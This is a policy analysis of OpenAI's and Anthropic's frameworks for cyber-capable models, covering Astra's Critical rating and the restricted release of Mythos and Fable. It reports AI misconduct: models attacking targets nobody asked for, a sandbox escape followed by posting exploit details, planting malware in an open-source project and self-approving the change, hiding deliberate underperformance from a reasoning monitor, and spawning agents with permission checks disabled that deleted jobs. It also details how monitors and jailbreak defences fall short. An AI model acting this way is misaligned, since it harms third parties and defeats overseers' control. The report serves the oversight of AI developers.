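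OpenAI justifies the threshold by arguing that someone acting alone with exploits for all software could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself. The duties therefore begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would end the halt, but OpenAI would also have to put the safeguards in place, because another passage requires them to sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues.

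In April 2025, OpenAI's framework had no standard for models that reached the Critical threshold. Its appendix on safeguards and security covered only the High threshold, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

### Who decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Reaching a preset score on a test suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper research such as expert testing. The group uses all the evidence, not just the scores, to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.

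The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. This person can accept remaining risks and act without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may supply evidence but have no vote.

The arrangement also depends on the staff who do the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, weeks before the Critical finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

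The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

The public announcement is a useful check because it prevents OpenAI from quietly lowering its standard. The comparison with the rival is a weaker check, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but once a dangerous model is available to everyone, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its published case for Astra's safeguards.

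### From the first High model to Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. Within days, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI law by not putting in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI rejected the group's reading of the framework.

Both sides can cite the framework's wording. Its list of duties unconditionally requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any High cyber model, which supports the Midas Project's position. But where OpenAI explains the danger of a model escaping its controls, it refers to High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A company could infer that a model without such autonomy does not need the safeguards.

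The July break-in at Hugging Face began while several OpenAI models were working on difficult tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal coding agents and largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident.

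In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the runs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the reason was the need to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and expand monitoring.

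Concern about Astra came from tests in early August that were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

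On August 18, OpenAI described the new controls in more detail. Research runs that execute model-written code now needed stronger isolation, and a single break-in was no longer meant to be enough to reach the internet. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators. If the investigators found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerted safety, security and research staff, who were expected to stop the run unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other runs.

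OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released it on September 3. OpenAI added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22 and treated both as High. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

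On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The result is less impressive because all the flaws were public and Astra's training data may have included some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI gave it but recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code.

OpenAI therefore made its own version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have memorised, and used them in its exploits.

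The most relevant evidence comes from attacks on real software in OpenAI's laboratory. Experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the software's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a chain of exploits that broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded 12 hours later.

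In the other attack, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one of them to give an ordinary user account full control. An intruder needs some access to the machine before attempting such an attack, but could get it through the browser.

These results clearly show that Astra can develop zero-day exploits with very little help. It is less clear whether it can do so in "many" hardened systems, because the results cover only one browser and one operating system. Some broader evidence comes from a new OpenAI test of 22 software components similar to those in its internal systems. Astra broke through 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol only one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

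The best evidence against the rating comes from tests by the security firm Irregular. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra had no public internet access in these tests but could use the web in OpenAI's laboratory, which may explain part of the difference. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". AISI's later Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's rating, though the same doubt about the meaning of "hardened" applies.

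The rating seems reasonable but cautious. OpenAI had some commercial interest in presenting Astra as exceptionally capable, but it also had good reason not to exaggerate, because the rating brought delays, extra costs and stricter limits on customers.

### Safeguards on the released model

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and tested it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had used automated attackers to write prompts that worked against its earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

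About one jailbreak in twelve still worked in this test, which examined the model without its other safeguards. In the public product, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns hacking. If so, a second model reviews the answer and blocks it if the risk is too high. For users without vetted access, the system also blocks some dual-use work, such as large-scale vulnerability research and combining several exploits into one attack.

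OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, found some that produced help with writing exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which must both unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to provide it. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

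For accounts that look risky, Astra refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally answer, and the monitoring considers more of the user's history. The added history helps catch attackers who split an operation into harmless-looking requests across several conversations, which checking one answer at a time can miss. Attackers may also split requests across separate accounts, which are harder to link, and OpenAI includes that tactic among the threats it plans for.

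The Hugging Face incident had shown that OpenAI also needed to stop attacks that no user requested. To test whether models would launch such attacks, OpenAI gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, made serious attacks on those targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging about the failure behind the incident, but OpenAI warns that it is weak evidence about other situations.

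As a second layer, OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs while Astra works, so some harm may occur before it reacts. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it reveals in its reasoning. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors and less than 11% of Astra's.

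That finding matters for the thresholds because a model that deliberately underperforms could get too low a rating. Astra did not hide its hacking ability, since it scored high enough to be Critical, but OpenAI acknowledges that it would probably not reliably detect deliberate underperformance in a later model.

### Vetted access through Daybreak

Safeguards this strict would also stop much legitimate security work. OpenAI therefore runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetted-access programme also known as Daybreak. Organisations can apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. An individual must also turn on stronger account security, because someone who steals a trusted account would get its privileges.

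OpenAI opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities in stages, first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, moving from standard access to Daybreak Blue raised the share of requests Astra completed from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

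Some limits remain under Daybreak Blue. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more general hacking requests, and OpenAI continues to monitor vetted users. But a proof-of-concept exploit is often most of what an attacker needs, so for these abilities safety depends more on whether OpenAI has vetted users correctly than on what the model refuses.

### Whether OpenAI kept its commitment

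Fortune (2026), reporting on the August announcement, said the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Whether the company did what the framework required depends partly on when the duty to halt began.

On August 7, OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, but its framework also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that standard, the requirement for extra safeguards applied to Astra from August 7.

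On that date, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. The two-week training pause is not evidence of a full halt on that date, because OpenAI's own account links it to the Hugging Face incident. That pause covered only certain training, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* argues that the measures were not a development freeze, since most research, product work and deployment went on. OpenAI itself spoke of "pacing" and a temporary slowdown.

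OpenAI could legitimately have ended the halt by specifying a standard for Critical models. In the system card's sections on internal deployment and preparedness, OpenAI describes many controls, including encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all tool use and alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use. But it does not set out a general standard for Critical models like the one the framework contains for High, or say that it had adopted one before work resumed.

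OpenAI's best defence is that the new requirements were the standard, even if it did not call them that. It had listed the main controls by August 7, and it restarted the largest run only after the new requirements were in place. OpenAI also has a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards, but it withholds parts that could help attackers. The report may contain a more precise standard, though outsiders cannot verify this.

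This defence also shows that the clause is weak. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion one night and published a list of controls the next day. If such a list counts as specifying a standard, the required halt could last only a few hours. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or to have anyone outside the company approve it.

The public evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. The company accepted real delays and greatly strengthened its controls before the release. But it did not stop all work on Astra and has not published a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but did not.

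On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December. Its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards from training to public release but is not a new framework. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops the work if a model gets online, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outside auditor could test requirements this specific, so they would make a useful Critical standard.

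### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI also sets cyber thresholds in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and serves as both the framework that California's AI law requires and the public summary of the one required by the EU's code of practice. OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. This lets the company use legislators' definitions in the *Frontier Governance Framework* while keeping its own in the *Preparedness Framework*.

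The legal document has three cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model offers help equivalent to that of public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing the bottlenecks to larger operations, and OpenAI illustrates this with the same two examples it uses for the High threshold. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

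The two documents define harm very differently, however. The legal document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* refers to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If it takes a High model to put that much at risk, a weaker model might already put $1 billion at risk. OpenAI says its tiers incorporate risk estimates but does not explain why such different levels of harm lead to the same thresholds.

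The two thresholds also have different consequences. Under the legal document, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but reaching Tier 3 does not require it to halt development. The document mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI made most of its August decisions about Astra before releasing the model.

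The duty to halt appears only in the document that OpenAI did not designate as its framework under California's law, so the state may find that duty harder to enforce. A regulator might still try to hold OpenAI to both documents, because OpenAI says that together they set out its practices.

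## Anthropic's scaling policy and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company nevertheless kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. OpenAI did have a written rule for its most capable hacking model, and it released that model four weeks after concluding that the rule might apply.

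### Cyber in successive versions of the policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, required Anthropic to apply a matching set of safeguards, such as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model crossed a capability threshold. The policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Cyber operations were the only entry on a separate list of abilities that Anthropic wanted to investigate because they might need stronger safeguards.

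Anthropic defined the entry as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. The definition covered advice as well as automation. It is less clear whether it covered espionage, because copying files is not destructive, although the example of hard-to-detect intrusions fits espionage well.

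This entry required very little of Anthropic. The company would consult experts, test its models and document notable results, but it could test them after release. It would also consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking abilities, without promising to adopt either.

Anthropic did not set a cyber threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or what safeguards should follow, and because it thought defenders might gain enough from the same abilities to make a stricter standard unnecessary. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It said it aimed to settle the cyber threshold in a future version of the policy.

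The next version, 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has no cyber threshold and drops the earlier cyber entry. Version 3.3, from May, revised one of the biological thresholds. The latest version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. None of its five listed changes concerns cyber, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview three months earlier.

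Anthropic did not discuss cyber misuse when it explained the rewrite, so its reasons for leaving it out must partly be inferred. One reason may be that the policy's definition of catastrophic risk refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and few cyberattacks would come close to that. Another may be Anthropic's experience with thresholds in general. Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because a model could approach a threshold without any test showing clearly whether it had crossed it.

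Anthropic does cover cyber offence, alongside CBRN threats, in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's AI law. The document's definition of catastrophic risk includes financial damage of $1 billion or a single incident that kills more than 50 people. OpenAI similarly has a separate document for regulators, which sets a lower bar for harm than its voluntary framework. But OpenAI's voluntary framework also has cyber thresholds, unlike Anthropic's.

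### What version 3 changed

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

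The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for all frontier developers, and a table lists both for each of the four thresholds. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic will advocate for them but does not commit to following them on its own. The table has no plan or recommendation for hacking.

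The second change is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. One goal is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined, which would also help with cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), one of the first two goals it met was an internal report on how changes to the way it retains user data could improve its safeguards. Data retention later became important for detecting cyberattacks.

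The third is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies its decision partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors in the report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve the report. OpenAI's clause on weakening safeguards after a rival's release has no such approval requirement. But Anthropic's reports have to cover only the four listed threats, and may leave out cyber.

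The gap also affects when Anthropic would have to pause. Version 3.4 contains two commitments to delay development or deployment, one for when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and one for when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could break into almost any system, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic could still choose to pause, since it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks appropriate.

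Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in how it treats models used only internally. OpenAI's Critical threshold creates duties during development, while Anthropic must include an internal model in a risk report if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Hacking ability alone does not trigger this requirement, but it can contribute indirectly because a misaligned model that is good at hacking can do more damage.

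### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, the day version 3.0 of its scaling policy took effect. Before doing so, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. On April 7, it published the model's *System Card* (2026) and announced that it would not make the model generally available.

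Anthropic restricted the release mainly because Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. One of the tests behind this finding used Firefox 147, an outdated version of Mozilla's browser. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts, five at each of 50 categories of crashes. The model had to work out which crashes were useful and then run its own code.

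Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all its successes relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests, it could use four bugs to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The tests ran without the browser's sandbox and other protections, so they measured only one part of an attack on a real user.

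Outside testers concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. A newer version later completed the industrial network simulation in AISI's tests. These results suggest that poorly defended organisations were most at risk, although a zero-day in a major operating system would endanger well-defended ones too.

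Anthropic also reported an incident in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and contact the researcher running the test. The model escaped, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

Anthropic chose not to release the model generally, although its policy permitted it to. In a footnote, the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model against the four threats and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even after a general release.

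Version 2.2 would not have required the restriction either, so the rewrite did not remove a rule that would have applied here. But limited release to selected users was the right response, and it is the kind of measure that Anthropic was supposed to consider under the old entry a year earlier.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic hoped to give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. The value of this head start depends on how long other developers take to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over other models was probably shorter, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to it in AISI's tests.

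### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

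Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. After using up their share of Anthropic's free credits, they paid $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security, and said it would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic used its classifiers to monitor the partners' requests without blocking any. The classifiers covered three categories: prohibited uses such as developing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. Blocking the first two would have stopped some misuse, but blocking exploit-writing would also have prevented partners from checking whether a flaw was real. The programme's safety therefore depended mostly on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing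 any misuse of the model.

The restricted release also depended on keeping unapproved users out, and in April that failed. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's review of the company's second risk report. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the model weights or customer data. Stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have stopped them, because they did not get access through a partner.

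At launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. Partners' results were more mixed. Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla praised the model, while curl's lead maintainer saw little improvement over older tools. The number of vulnerabilities found is also an incomplete measure of success because it doesn't show whether anyone has fixed them.

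In June, Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners a successor, Mythos 5, and extended access to the US government and approved biology researchers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes Anthropic's plans for broader trusted-user programmes later. Mythos 5 was priced at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the old price, so a smaller organisation could afford more searching if it could get access.

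### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a version for everyone. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 but additional safeguards that, according to the models' joint system card, block work in high-risk areas, including biology and cybersecurity. This lets the public use the model for most work while Anthropic reserves its most dangerous abilities for organisations it has approved.

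In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Its scaling policy contained no threshold for cyber, so Anthropic recognised this one after building the models.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts cyber requests into those Fable should answer, those it should answer while Anthropic monitors them, and those to block. Anthropic had outlined the approach in April, when it planned to block prohibited uses in any widely released model with strong hacking abilities, and high-risk dual uses "in many or most cases". Under that plan, Fable would refuse to write a worm and usually refuse to write an exploit, but could often help a programmer look for flaws.

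When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a blocked response unless they set up this fallback themselves, according to Natural20, an AI newsletter. The newsletter also cites Anthropic's figure that the fallback occurs in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Interrupting even 5% of sessions is a lot if most of those users are harmless. If one session in 10,000 involves an attacker, and the safeguards catch every attacker while interrupting 5% of all sessions, only one interrupted session in 500 is malicious. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the safeguards trigger too often but thinks critics make the wrong comparison. He argues that without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have given the public Mythos, and everyone would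 have had to use Opus all the time. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and eventually to 0.1%.

The fallback also has a weakness, because Opus can help attackers too. Attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models in every case described in Anthropic's September misuse report, which covered December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Sending a request to Opus denies an attacker Fable's extra ability but still gives them the kind of model that attackers were already using, although Opus has its own safeguards and may still refuse.

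On the other hand, Mythos does not appear in those cases, which is some evidence that restricting it worked. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

Fable's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to compare requests over time to catch attackers who split an operation across several requests. According to rud.is, it has caught several attacks this way, including some in which criminals used a customer's stolen account against that same customer. The rule is a serious drawback for organisations such as banks and hospitals that want their suppliers to keep no data.

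After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models in June, the company restored Fable worldwide in early July and published more detail about its cyber safeguards. It also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which range from those that unlock only minor misbehaviour to those that unlock a wide range of harmful help. Anthropic argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe these differences. Without one, a government can struggle to tell whether a newly discovered jailbreak justifies removing a model from the market.

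Organisations that want the unrestricted abilities have to convince Anthropic that they should have them. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described a due diligence process that considers an applicant's overall trustworthiness and how beneficial its intended use is. These criteria are sensible but leave most of the judgment to the company. An independent researcher might find it much harder to prove their trustworthiness than an equally skilled penetration-testing firm with a good reputation.

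Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The clearest change by November was that Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access in its announcement of the 5.2 models, whereas rud.is had still described Mythos as available by invitation only in August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also links to an update that substantially reduced false alarms from Fable 5's biology safeguards.

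### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. The 186-page report follows the policy's four threats, so it has no chapter on cyber and no rating for it. According to rud.is, however, hacking influenced more of the changes in the report than any other subject.

The most important of these changes was that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the AISI tests in which models with internet access attacked real targets. AISI ran the tests in late July, after the coverage date. In ten of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5, without its normal safeguards, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

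In the most serious case, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The agent had searched for its target by keyword and found the wrong project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and submitted a real bug fix that hid a program for installing malware. It then used a second account to approve its own change.

Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution, which was a reasonable response to surprising evidence. The incident could change a rating only because no one had asked for the attack, which made it a question of misalignment. The policy had no rating that Anthropic could have raised if a criminal had directed the same model to carry out the same attack.

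The report also disclosed that Anthropic's monitor checks only 0.2% of exchanges in one type of internal traffic, in which models use tools. The cyber incidents behind the new rating all occurred in traffic sampled at that rate, according to rud.is. If Anthropic picks exchanges independently, the monitor has about an 18% chance of checking any part of an attack that takes 100 exchanges (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). By contrast, the monitor checks a quarter of the potentially harmful actions that models take through common coding tools.

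Anthropic's disclosure about distillation also matters for the split between Fable and Mythos. In distillation, someone trains a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the new model improves on high-risk tests of coding, cyber offence or biology. The company rewrites some of Fable's visible reasoning to make copying harder. This clearly reduced the gains in cyber, but Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

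The weights could also be stolen. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not states that attack with new zero-days, which Anthropic believes no frontier developer can currently stop. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, a thief who copied them could run the model without Fable's safeguards and without applying for access.

Anthropic said in the report that it did not need to pause development if it followed its safeguards, but the same report described a lapse in them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate the models' answers. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the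 records of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic had not been monitoring any of the agents and learned of the problem from the deletions. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

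The company also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which it described as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. It was using the model heavily and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted a critic who found it notable that Anthropic had not committed to an internal pause while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra. Withholding Model 2 from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but does not address theft or what the model might do inside the company.

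### Whether Anthropic should have a cyber threshold

The best argument for leaving the matter to Anthropic's judgment is that this approach worked with Mythos Preview. The company went from first internal use to a limited release in six weeks, without having to decide whether the model met a definition written in an earlier year. A threshold based on finding zero-days might have missed the model's clearest advance, which Epoch AI found was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic could also tailor its response by releasing the model only to defenders. A rule prohibiting release would have left those defenders without it.

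OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports this argument. Its rule was strict on paper, but the company wrote the standard for meeting it in the same weeks that it prepared the release. A written threshold can therefore leave a company almost as free as it would be without one.

But the Mythos decision is only one case, and the conditions were unusually favourable because Anthropic led its competitors, so waiting was less of a disadvantage than it might be next time. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Anthropic could have argued that restricting its own would achieve little. Such a rival model may now exist. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5. The policy would not prevent Anthropic from releasing the next Mythos to everyone on those grounds.

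The lack of a rule on hacking ability also weakens the policy's checks on Anthropic. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, which the company must investigate, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. An employee who thought a release was reckless because of the model's hacking ability could raise the concern, but both the employee and the reviewer would have difficulty identifying a breach.

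Anthropic's current policy requires it to either maintain the safeguards it describes in a risk report or disclose significant changes to them, so it would be hard to abandon a described restriction quietly. Its compliance framework also covers cyber offence and has a legal purpose. In June 2026, the company proposed stricter rules for itself and its competitors, calling on governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and disclose incidents (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's position would be more convincing if the proposal were law. Its policy still allows it to change its safeguards if it discloses significant changes, which is a much weaker constraint than a requirement to keep them.

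A separate objection is that a private company decided which defenders would get help first. Most of the launch partners are very large technology companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that compete with those of firms left off the list. A regional hospital or a small software supplier had no obvious way to challenge its exclusion.

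The selection is defensible because these companies make software that billions of people use, so a flaw they fix protects many organisations that never use Mythos. The Linux Foundation's inclusion and the donations to open-source groups extend the benefit to software that no large company owns. But software that a hospital or factory commissioned for itself does not benefit, because partners have no reason to examine it. Opening applications to more organisations addresses part of this problem, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

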